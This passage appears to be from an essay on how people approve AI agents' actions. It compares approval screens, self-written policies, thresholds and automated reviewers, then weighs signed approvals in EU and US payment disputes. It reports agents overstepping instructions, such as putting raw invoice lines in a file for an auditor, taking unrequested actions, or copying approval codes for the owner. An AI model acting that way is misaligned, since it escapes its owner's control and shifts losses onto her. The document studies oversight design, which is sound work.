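A request can look harmless even when the action breaks an instruction. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. While preparing the totals, the agent copies individual invoice lines into a file, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

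Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each used one of four approval screens. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The plainest screen briefly described the next action. Another gave the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third, the log screen, also quoted the user's original instruction and listed everything the agent had done in chronological order.

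The consequence screen showed the same facts as the log, arranged differently. The original instruction was at the top. Just above the buttons, one sentence stated that the file came from the raw invoice lines and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. Volunteers could open the log entries that this sentence was based on. The screen didn't call the action a violation, so they still had to compare it with the instruction themselves.

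| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.7 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 2.1 |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 2.7 |
| Instruction and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 3.5 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is the approval rate for legitimate requests divided by the approval rate for unsafe ones. If 90% of an agent's requests are legitimate, an approval on the plainest screen raises an outsider's confidence that the request was legitimate from 90% to about 94%. An approval on the consequence screen raises it to about 97%.

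Volunteers made better decisions with the consequence screen, but the median decision took twice as long as with the short description, and they rated the work as much more demanding (43.0 against 27.3 on a standard questionnaire). They also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 on the plainest screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, whether in a log or on a consequence screen. After statistical adjustment, volunteers' approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. A plain log may work just as well, though it seems to take about five seconds longer to read. When a violation ran through several intermediate steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each format.

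Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay suspicious. Someone whose agent goes wrong once a month would probably check less. The sentence about the consequence was also always correct in the study. In practice, a separate program has to work out the consequence from a record of what the agent did, and the program that Hossain and colleagues built detected 107 of 120 violations in tests. When the program misses a violation, an owner who trusts the sentence may check less than she would with a bare list. A service that uses such a screen should at least include the sentence and the original instruction in the data she signs, so that the signed record includes what the service showed her.

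### Rules that people write for themselves

Better screens take longer to read, which is a reason to ask for approval less often. Yan's August 2026 experiment, which had 113 participants, also tested one way of doing this. One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions of the simulated day, seven of which were unrequested. For another group of 44, a language model had cleared eight of the actions in advance, so they decided on only the other ten.

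The remaining 35 participants wrote their own policy before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 40%, compared with 54% in the group with the language model and 60% in the group that decided everything. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

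The "allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among the people who decided on every action. Even if they approved every necessary action, their approval rate for necessary actions would be at most 1.5 times their rate for unrequested ones.

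Part of the difference may be selection. People who chose "never" for private information saw no requests about it, so the more permissive participants were left to answer. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all the unrequested actions in this group went ahead, even with those blocked by "never" rules included in the total. The experiment doesn't show what else contributed, but perhaps people felt that writing rules had already protected them.

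Asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. The policies cut requests from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted setup time. They would have protected people better if more of the rules had decided requests in advance. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

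Yan suggests narrower rules, which the experiment didn't test. For example, a rule could let the agent write to a particular person but make it ask about new recipients. An "allow" rule is evidence of standing permission, much like the limits an owner signs before a purchase. When a rule makes the agent ask, the evidence is only as good as the answer it gets.

### Copying a number

Number matching makes people look at the login page because they have to copy a number from it into their phones. Each login attempt has its own number, so an intruder gains nothing by sending repeated requests, as CISA explains.

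Typing the number appears to matter. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested a version in which both screens display a code and the user only compares the two and taps. Their 65 participants each made 24 logins, and the codes differed in half of them. Although the researchers had explained the method and let them practise, participants approved about half of the fraudulent logins and about 97% of the genuine ones, so they were only about twice as likely to approve a genuine login as a fraudulent one. In the studies Weinert reports, the method that eliminated fatigue attacks made users type the number, but it also gave them more details about the login. The settings differ too, since the participants in Jubur and colleagues' study were role-playing with borrowed devices.

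Requiring people to copy something before they approve need not annoy them much. *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in 'Just Tap' Push-Based Authentication* describes a method in which users repeat on the phone what the browser shows, such as a shape or a direction. Participants rated several versions of this method about as highly as a simple tap and higher than entering a PIN.

For an agent's request, though, a copied number proves only that someone saw the number. The owner can copy it without reading the payee or the amount, and an agent that can read one screen and type on the other could copy it for her. A bank could get a better check for the same effort by asking her to type the amount from the printer's invoice. If the invoice was for 480 euros and the agent had requested 4,800, the amounts would not match. This works only if she received the invoice from the printer and not through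 the agent, and there is no obvious equivalent for approving a post.

### Changing how a request looks or how long it takes

Varying the warnings slowed habituation in the three-week experiment by Vance and colleagues. Assuming the students accepted every safe app, the ratio at the end was about 4.2 for those whose warnings kept changing and 2.2 for the others. The four changes were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom, which had held attention best among 12 variations tested with brain scans. The researchers also review a 2007 experiment in which people ignored a warning less often in risky situations if its buttons changed places.

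Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, says in BYU News' *Study of Android users* that the trick is to vary warnings enough to get attention without annoying people. But the owner learns to recognise her bank's real approval screen by its appearance, so if that changes every time, a false screen may fool her more easily. A bank could keep the frame constant and vary only the part with the payment details. The signature covers the same details whatever the screen looks like, but the bank should record which version it sent.

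The case for delays is weaker. A service can keep the "Approve" button inactive for a few seconds, as Android's protected prompt did to prevent accidental presses. This proves that the request was on the screen for that long, but not that anybody read it. Spending longer on a request doesn't necessarily make people more careful, either. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent more time on the log than on the consequence screen, but approved more unsafe requests with the log. A forced wait could also irritate people who already dislike frequent prompts. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of phone approvals for logins at a university, found that each approval took only 7.82 seconds on average, but repeated prompts during the day were still a common complaint.

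For actions that the user can undo, Yan proposes a countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. This may be convenient, but it gives up approval, because the record would be the same whether the user agreed or was asleep. If the service instead obtains the user's signature and then waits an hour before acting, she can still change her mind, and the service has proof that she approved.

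### Approving a whole plan

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, so it may be better to ask them to approve a plan. A long task can also go wrong after the user has approved the plan. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the best moments to ask during a task. They interviewed eight people who had supervised agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end, when one early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. But one also said that if he had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

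Researchers built a model that decides where to place checks by comparing the time a check takes with the time a late correction would take. With 48 participants, this cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Because the participants were repairing an agent's mistakes, the results show when a check saves time, but not whether people would refuse an action they didn't want.

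An approved plan proves more when it is more exact. An owner who signs "order posters, pay the printer, announce the reading" has given standing permission to pay any printer any amount. A single signature can cover each action exactly if the plan includes the printer's account number, the price of 480 euros and the full text of the post, and if the bank and the social platform each check the action they carry out against the plan.

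Agents often can't supply such details at the start, because they discover them along the way. Every change then needs a new approval. The user also can't tell from a plan what the agent will do wrong later. In the auditor example, the user could have approved in good faith a plan to "send the summary totals", and the agent could still have put the invoice lines in the file.

### Asking only above a threshold

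A service can also ask for approval only when an action costs more than a set amount, can't be undone or is unusual. According to *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, users wanted notices about logins from a new device or location, and especially about logins that looked suspicious. For payments, the equivalent would be a new payee or an unusually large bill.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how often a coding agent should ask. The simulation involved no human reviewers. It assumes a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches her capacity. From then on, her reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%:

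reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, she reaches the minimum after 65 requests. Turan applied this to 125 actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of the actions.

Turan acknowledges that too many requests make things worse in the simulation because it assumes that the reviewer tires, so the result is not evidence that real people behave this way. The simulation also overstates the reviewer's accuracy. Its reviewer starts out making no mistakes, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved many unsafe requests in a session of only 20 minutes. A less obvious result is that, even under the best policy, the agent asked for approval for 64% to 72% of the actions, depending on the reviewer's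 capacity. The automated risk scores were poor on these hard cases, so an agent that seldom asked would have carried out many dangerous actions without anyone seeing them.

People may also disagree about where to put the threshold. Turan had language models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. This is a reason to let the owner set the threshold.

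A threshold in euros is easy to apply, but an agent could make ten payments of 480 euros under a 500-euro limit unless the bank adds them up. It is harder to judge whether an action can be reversed. A post costs nothing to publish and the owner can delete it, but readers may already have copied it. Below the threshold, the service has only the owner's standing permission and can't later prove that she approved the particular action.

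### Handing routine decisions to software

An automated reviewer can examine every action without getting tired. Claude Code's reviewer lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where testers refused 13.6%. It became the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic announced on 22 October that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. In Claude Code, after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to go back to approving or refusing actions.

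In that experiment, adding a human check to the automated one would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. The software blocked 800 commands that testers had approved.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker because a model graded the sessions and the people who used automated review may have differed from those who didn't.

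Automated review has limits too. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission when the request was ambiguous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Using software to select what a person sees doesn't stop unrequested actions if the person then approves them. In Yan's experiment, the language model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants, which is the best a filter can do, but the participants still approved 46% of them.

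An outsider can still learn a lot from automated review about whether an action was harmless. Suppose again that nine in ten requests are acceptable, and that the software stops 89% of the unacceptable ones and none of the acceptable ones. The odds that an action that gets through is acceptable rise from 9 to 1 to about 82 to 1. The owner's approval on the consequence screen would raise them only to about 32 to 1.

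But the software checks for harm. It can't detect that a post announces the reading for seven o'clock when the owner wanted eight, unless somebody has given it the right time. Its decision also isn't evidence that she approved the post, because the decision would have been the same if she had never heard of the post. If the operator signs the decision, the signature proves only that its software ran a check. A log should therefore record whether a person or a program approved each action.

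### Few requests or many?

One reason to reserve human approval for a few important actions is that a screen that makes people read is practical only if a service uses it sparingly. At the median time for the consequence screen, 40 requests a day would take the owner about 22 minutes, and she would probably start skimming long before the end. Five would take less than three minutes. Software also seems better than most people at catching dangerous commands, so it makes sense to save her attention for questions that only she can answer.

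The case for asking about more actions is that whoever decides beforehand which ones are important may get it wrong. In the auditor example, the step that mattered looked trivial when the agent took it. Turan's simulation emphasises fatigue, but even there, asking about most actions is the better policy when the software can't tell which are dangerous. Also, if an action goes ahead without a request, nobody can later prove that the owner approved it.

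It still seems better to ask people to approve only a few actions, provided that the service checks whether they read what it shows them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, and watching for review times that don't increase as the actions become more complex. A bank could use planted requests to measure what share of unacceptable payments its customers approve. It would have to make sure that no payment goes through when a customer approves a planted request, and it should use few of them, since each one is another interruption.

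The bank could ask someone at the bookshop to approve the first payment to any new payee and any bill above 200 euros. The social platform could ask about every public post, and both could ask about any change to who can use the accounts. The agent could buy postage stamps without asking, up to a monthly limit. The 480-euro payment to the printer might then be one of only two or three requests that day.

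## How much does a signed approval count for in a dispute?

Suppose the bookshop owner asks her bank in August to return the 480 euros it paid the printer in June. The bank has a valid signature, made with her passkey, that covers the payee, account number and amount, with the user-verification flag set to 1. How much the signature helps the bank depends on what she says happened.

| Her account | What the signature establishes | What remains in dispute | Evidence that would help |
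|---|---|---|---|
| She never saw the request | Her enrolled key signed this payment | Who used the key | Attestation, copies of the passkey on other devices, who else knows her PIN |
| Her screen showed 48 euros | Her key signed 480 euros | What the screen displayed | Which software drew the screen, and whether the agent could alter it |
| The agent approved it itself | Her enrolled key signed this payment | Whether software could use the key, and whether she arranged that | The type of authenticator, her settings, how many seconds the answer took |

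### Two meanings of non-repudiation

Cryptographers say that a digital signature provides non-repudiation, meaning that only the holder of the private key could have made it. The legal question is whether this person authorised this act. A signature can fully meet the cryptographic definition and still not rule out any of her three stories.

Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli pointed out in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000) that people have always been able to repudiate a signature on paper. The supposed signer can say that it is a forgery, or that it is genuine but somebody obtained it by fraud or undue pressure. If she calls it a forgery, the party relying on it normally has to prove that it is hers. Treating a digital signature as impossible to deny would instead require her to prove that someone else had used her key.

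Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier warned in *Ten Risks of PKI* (2000) that under the digital signature laws of Utah and Washington, a person with a certified key could be responsible for whatever the key signed, even if a virus had used the key. Utah repealed its law in 2006. Under English law, a bank that pays a cheque with a forged signature generally bears the loss, however good the forgery. In *Electronic Commerce: Who Carries the Risk of Fraud?* (2000), Nicholas Bohm, Ian Brown and Brian Gladman objected to banks using their contracts to move that risk to online customers, who were no better able than the bank to detect a forgery.

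### What a European bank has to prove

Article 72 of PSD2, the EU's current payment services directive, applies when a customer denies authorising a payment. According to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical breakdown. Under the article's second paragraph, which the legal website Lewik reproduces, the recorded use of a payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment, or that the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The bank needs supporting evidence to prove fraud or gross negligence.

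The words "not necessarily" leave the court room for judgement. It may find a passkey signature convincing if the key was in attested hardware, nobody else had the PIN and the printer had delivered posters, but it can reject a signature from a passkey in a browser extension that reports checks it never makes.

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer can lose up to 50 euros if someone stole or misused her card or login details, and the whole amount if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

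A business may not have these protections, because PSD2 lets it agree with its bank that Article 72 and the limits on the payer's loss won't apply. Member states can extend the consumer rules to very small firms, so a bookshop with three employees may have full protection in one country and only what its contract provides in another.

The EU is about to replace these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the compromise text of 17 April. Where PSD2 requires the bank to prove that it *authenticated* the payment, Article 55 of the new text requires proof that the payer *authorised* it. The text also states that even strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint on an enrolled phone, does not necessarily prove this.

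Article 55 also requires the bank to invite the owner to describe the events leading up to the payment before it concludes that she authorised it, and bars the bank from treating her silence alone as proof against her. Asking for her account is useful in disputes about agents, because the bank can't know which evidence matters until it knows whether she is complaining about a stolen phone, a false screen or her own software.

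The text defines an authorised payment as one the payer has consented to, in a form that she and the bank have agreed. If her screen showed 48 euros and the bank paid 480, she has a good argument that she never consented to the 480, even though her signature covers it. The bank would reply that she agreed to treat a fingerprint as consent. Her case seems stronger if the bank's app displayed the amount, and weaker if she chose to read it in her agent's chat window.

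If a bank skips the fingerprint check under an exemption from strong authentication and the payment was unauthorised, the payer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. That risk makes the exemptions that suit agents' small purchases less attractive to banks. But the rule doesn't help an owner who gave a valid standing permission, because then the payment was authorised.

The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament still has to hold its second reading, so the regulation is not yet law. It would apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so PSD2 will govern most disputes until at least autumn 2028.

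### What European law requires of a signature

A separate EU law, the eIDAS regulation, covers electronic signatures on any kind of document. It recognises three levels of signature. The lowest can be as simple as a typed name, and a court cannot reject it as evidence just because it is electronic.

An *advanced* signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be capable of identifying her, and reveal any later change to the signed data. She must also be able, "with a high level of confidence", to make it under her sole control.

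A passkey signature over a digest of the payment makes later changes to the payment easy to detect. It is harder to show that the signatory had sole control of the key. A key in a phone that only the owner can unlock has a good chance of meeting this condition. A synced passkey on a family computer is less likely to meet it, and a key in a file that the agent can read should fail. eIDAS also allows a provider to keep the key on a server if the signatory reliably controls its use. Identifying the signatory also depends on the bank's enrolment records, because a passkey does not contain its owner's name.

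A *qualified* signature adds a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU, and some countries give it more weight. In German civil procedure, a valid qualified signature counts as authentic unless facts raise serious doubt that the named person made the declaration, so the owner would need more than a simple denial to challenge it.

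Even a qualified signature does not solve the display problem. The certified device must not alter the data or prevent the signatory from seeing it before she signs, but eIDAS does not require the device to have its own screen. Investigators could find that the signature was valid even though a compromised computer had shown the signatory false text, as happened in the Bybit theft.

Under eIDAS, a signatory is a natural person, so when an agent signs a purchase with its own key, the result isn't the owner's electronic signature. It may still be useful evidence of what the agent did within the limits the owner set.

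### What an American bank has to prove

If the owner were an American consumer with a personal account, Regulation E would apply to her bank transfers and debit card payments. As in the EU, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives typical limits on a consumer's loss from unauthorised payments: 50 dollars for credit cards and up to 500 dollars for debit cards, if she notifies her bank in time. A debit customer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

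However, under an exception in Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave her means of access to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary applies the exception even when a relative or colleague exceeds the authority given. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers the position largely settled for AI agents too, and concludes that a user who hands over credentials is generally responsible to the bank for what the agent does with them.

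On this reading, the bank hardly needs a signed approval, because proof that the owner gave the agent access would be enough, even if the agent paid 4,800 dollars instead of 480. She could still use the missing approval against the agent's operator, which may have promised to ask before each payment.

Others find the law less clear. The exception refers to a "person", and Regulation E does not state whether an AI agent counts as one. Chargeflow, which handles card disputes for shops, discusses this question in *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) and a companion guide. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, says it is uncertain how the existing protections apply. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that agents could greatly increase what banks have to refund. Goodwin's reading seems the more natural one when a user knowingly gives an agent her login. It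 is less convincing when a criminal has taken over the agent, because the commentary treats transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud as unauthorised.

A business account like the bookshop's falls outside Regulation E. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its business customer can agree on a security procedure for transfers. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment as the customer's, even if she didn't authorise it. She can avoid the loss by proving that the payment didn't come from anyone she had entrusted with payments or anyone who got access through her own systems. That would be hard to prove if her agent runs on her own computer. A signed approval counts for a lot here, because the bank only has to show that it followed the procedure.

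Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this by any means, including by showing how well a security procedure works. The Act doesn't presume that a signature made with a person's key was that person's act, so a shop that relied on a passkey would have to explain to the court how the passkey was enrolled, what the authenticator checks and why someone else probably didn't use it.

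| Rules | Main burden | When the customer bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PSD2, consumer | The bank must prove authentication, which may not be enough to prove authorisation | She authorised it, or was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| New EU regulation, consumer | The bank must prove authorisation | The same, with more exceptions for fraud |
| Regulation E, consumer | The bank must prove authorisation | She authorised it or gave access to the person who made the transfer |
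| Article 4A, business | The bank must prove that it followed a reasonable agreed procedure | She can't prove that the breach came from outside her staff and systems |

No refund rule applies to the bookshop's post. An author who sued over it would normally have to prove that the shop was responsible, and a judge would weigh a signed approval as one piece of evidence. The shop could be responsible even without a signed approval, since businesses are often responsible for what they publish through their own accounts.

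### Regulators and card networks on purchases by agents

Regulators have mostly applied existing law to agents and asked whether it needs to change. In March 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority committed to considering new rules for agents' payments, according to Payment Expert (2026). The same month, the UK's competition authority confirmed that consumer law applies to transactions by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. In its July consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, the UK government asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

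Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the main difficulty is deciding when a payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. A signed approval of the exact payment largely resolves this, because there is no wider instruction to interpret, as there would be with a standing permission such as "pay the suppliers' bills".

As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance on agents from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in September that it was too early for new laws on agents and warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. He also said that audit trails show what really happened. An audit trail can show which program sent a payment request, but a trail that the agent's operator wrote is weak evidence that the owner approved the payment.

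Visa released rules for agents' purchases on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* reports that these rules hold a cardholder responsible for an agent's purchase as if she had made it herself. If she denies authorising it, her bank uses the existing dispute category for purchases made without the physical card. Further Visa rules on 24 October gave agent platforms new duties but created no separate dispute procedure.

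In that category, the shop usually bears the loss unless it can produce good evidence. If the customer's bank authenticated her during the purchase, liability for fraud generally moves to the bank. Shops therefore have a strong financial reason to want proof of approval.

The types of evidence that Visa accepts date from before AI agents. TinyFish's *The dispute file is the spec* lists proof that the shop verified the cardholder's identity, proof of delivery to a verified address, and a match between the device and card details and those of an earlier, undisputed purchase. A match suggests that the same customer made both purchases, because a thief would probably use a different device. It is weaker evidence when an agent runs on its operator's server. Thousands of customers may appear to use the same device, and every purchase by one customer's agent will match the last, including any that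 she never approved.

Visa also requires cardholder-defined instructions and order confirmations that are kept for 120 days, according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. That may be long enough for a card dispute but not for every legal claim. Under the new EU regulation, a payer would have up to 18 months after the debit to report an unauthorised payment. A service that wants to rely on the payer's approval should keep its evidence for at least that long.

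Even complete records may not settle a dispute about how good the agent's choice was. TinyFish repeats Goodwin's example of an agent that books a flight on the right route and within budget, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The customer authorised a purchase of that kind, so a signed record of her limits would help the airline, even though no sensible traveller would have chosen the ticket.

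American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases made through agents registered with it, according to TechRound. The company therefore doesn't have to decide whether the customer approved the purchase or her agent misunderstood her. The promise is voluntary and covers only agents that the company has accepted. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists the allocation of liability among the things that still have to evolve.

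### The chip-and-PIN disputes

British banks and their customers have argued over a similar record. By 2006, British shoppers had to enter a PIN for most card purchases instead of signing a slip. When a customer disputed a payment or a cash withdrawal, the bank could check a log recording that a machine had read the card's chip and that the PIN was correct. Many banks concluded that the customer had either made the transaction or been careless with the PIN.

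The banks had good reasons to trust the system. Chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, and the industry reported that card fraud in British shops fell by about two thirds between 2004 and 2007. Some customers also lie, or have relatives who borrow their cards. If banks refunded everyone who denied a transaction, honest customers would eventually pay for it.

In *Job v Halifax* (2009), Alain Job denied making cash machine withdrawals of about £2,100 that his bank said were his. The county court judge found it more likely than not that someone had used the genuine card with the correct PIN, and Job lost. Critics complained that the bank had not kept cryptographic data from the withdrawals, which an independent expert could have examined.

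A year later, Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer, Ross Anderson and Mike Bond reported in *Chip and PIN is Broken* that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing the PIN while the records showed that the PIN had been verified. The industry replied that the method was complicated and that it had no evidence of criminals using it. In 2015, Houda Ferradi and colleagues described a 2011 French case in which criminals made about 7,000 fraudulent transactions with modified cards. So the banks were probably right about most disputed transactions but wrong to treat the record as conclusive.

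Anderson also thought the burden of proof affected security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he compared the United States, where banks had to refund customers or prove them wrong, with Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers in practice had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, and he thought this was because they had a reason to spend the money well. The countries differed in other ways too, but his explanation is plausible, because a bank that can always blame the customer has little reason to look for faults in its own system.

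German courts took a middle course. In 2004, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that when a thief uses a stolen card with the correct PIN soon after the theft, a court may infer that the customer had kept the PIN with the card. The customer can rebut this inference by showing a serious possibility that something else happened. In a 2016 case about a 235,000-euro online transfer, the same court allowed an inference of authorisation only if the security system was practically impossible to get around at the time and the bank had applied it properly and without faults. It also held that customers don't have to prove a specific technical failure.

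That test would suit passkey approvals well. A court could infer that the owner approved the 480-euro payment if the bank first showed that her key was in attested hardware, that user verification worked and that the bank's own app displayed the payment. The bank has most of this evidence and can keep it. She could then answer with facts she is likely to know, such as that her son has a fingerprint enrolled on the phone or that she was on a flight at the time. The court should not draw the same inference from a synced passkey in a faulty browser extension.

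### When she approved without reading

The hardest cases are those where the owner approved the payment without reading it. Suppose the agent asked for 4,800 euros instead of 480, her screen showed 4,800, and she touched the sensor while serving a customer. Her signature is the bank's best evidence that she authorised the payment. She will normally lose at most 50 euros if it counts as unauthorised, but if it counts as authorised, she may lose the extra 4,320 euros unless the printer returns them.

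Contract law offers little help to someone who approves an AI agent's action without reading the details. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to it. Someone who signs is generally bound unless there was fraud or misrepresentation. That exception would protect the agent's owner if the approval screen showed a false amount, but not if the owner ignored a correct one.

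Therefore, the last of the six claims that a full proof of approval has to support, that the person considered the action, usually matters least in court, though it matters a great deal in judging whether she wanted the payment. People approve many actions they don't want, especially after dozens of requests, so an approval can be strong evidence that she is bound even when it is weak evidence of what she wanted.

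Shops have a fair case for this result. The printer who receives a signed order and prints the posters can't know whether the customer read her screen. If she could cancel just by saying she hadn't, no approval would be final, and dishonest customers would get free goods. Strong proof also helps honest customers. A customer who disputes a payment has a much better claim if the bank is supposed to have a signature for every payment and has none for that one. Her claim is better still if there is a signed refusal.

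But the customer has little control over how the requests are designed. The agent's operator decides how often to interrupt her, and the bank or shop decides how clearly to show the amount. If her signature makes her liable for every loss, they can add more confirmations to protect themselves, even when this makes her less likely to read any of them. As with chip and PIN, they have less reason to prevent mistakes if they don't pay for them.

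Under the new EU regulation, a bank must bear the loss in two situations even if it can prove that the payer approved the payment. The first is when a criminal uses the bank's own communication channels to pretend to be the bank and tricks a consumer into approving a payment. The bank must refund her if she reports the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, unless she was grossly negligent. The second is when the bank has good reason to suspect fraud and doesn't suspend the payment, unless the payer acted fraudulently.

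Neither rule covers an honest agent's mistake. A similar rule for agents could leave the payment valid, so that the printer keeps what he is owed. It could also make the operator bear the loss if its agent got the amount wrong or sent the owner more requests than anyone could reasonably have read. The bank or the operator would have to keep a record of the requests and the owner's answers, because she can't reconstruct it later.

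### The owner who lets software approve

Finally, suppose the owner gets tired of the requests and sets up a program that approves every one. The bank then receives valid signatures for payments nobody saw.

She would probably bear the loss in the EU. A court could find that she had consented in advance to whatever the program approved, so that the payments were authorised. Or it could find that they were unauthorised but that she had been grossly negligent, because payers have to take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. Gross negligence would be harder to establish if the agent's operator had offered automatic approval as an ordinary setting and she hadn't understood what it did.

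In the United States, a customer who gives the program her means of access could be responsible under Regulation E until she tells the bank to stop. Switching the program off would not be enough if a copy of the credentials still worked somewhere else. The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describe a similar case, in which someone programs a computer to order goods in their name when stocks run low. An order the computer sends counts as that person's act, even if nobody looked at it.

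These results are reasonable between the owner and a bank that didn't know about the program, because it would be unfair to let her keep the convenience of automatic approval and disown only the payments that went wrong. But her responsibility for the payments doesn't mean that a human approved them. If the bookshop's or a regulator's rules required a person to check each payment above 200 euros, nobody did, and an auditor who relied on the signatures would wrongly conclude that someone had.

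The bank may also have trouble proving what she did. It could point to approvals at three in the morning, or to 200 answers that each took less than half a second. If she had added a random delay, the signatures might look like those of a careful customer. She could then admit that her software had answered, which would probably make her liable, or falsely deny knowing anything about it, and the bank could not use the signatures to disprove her denial.
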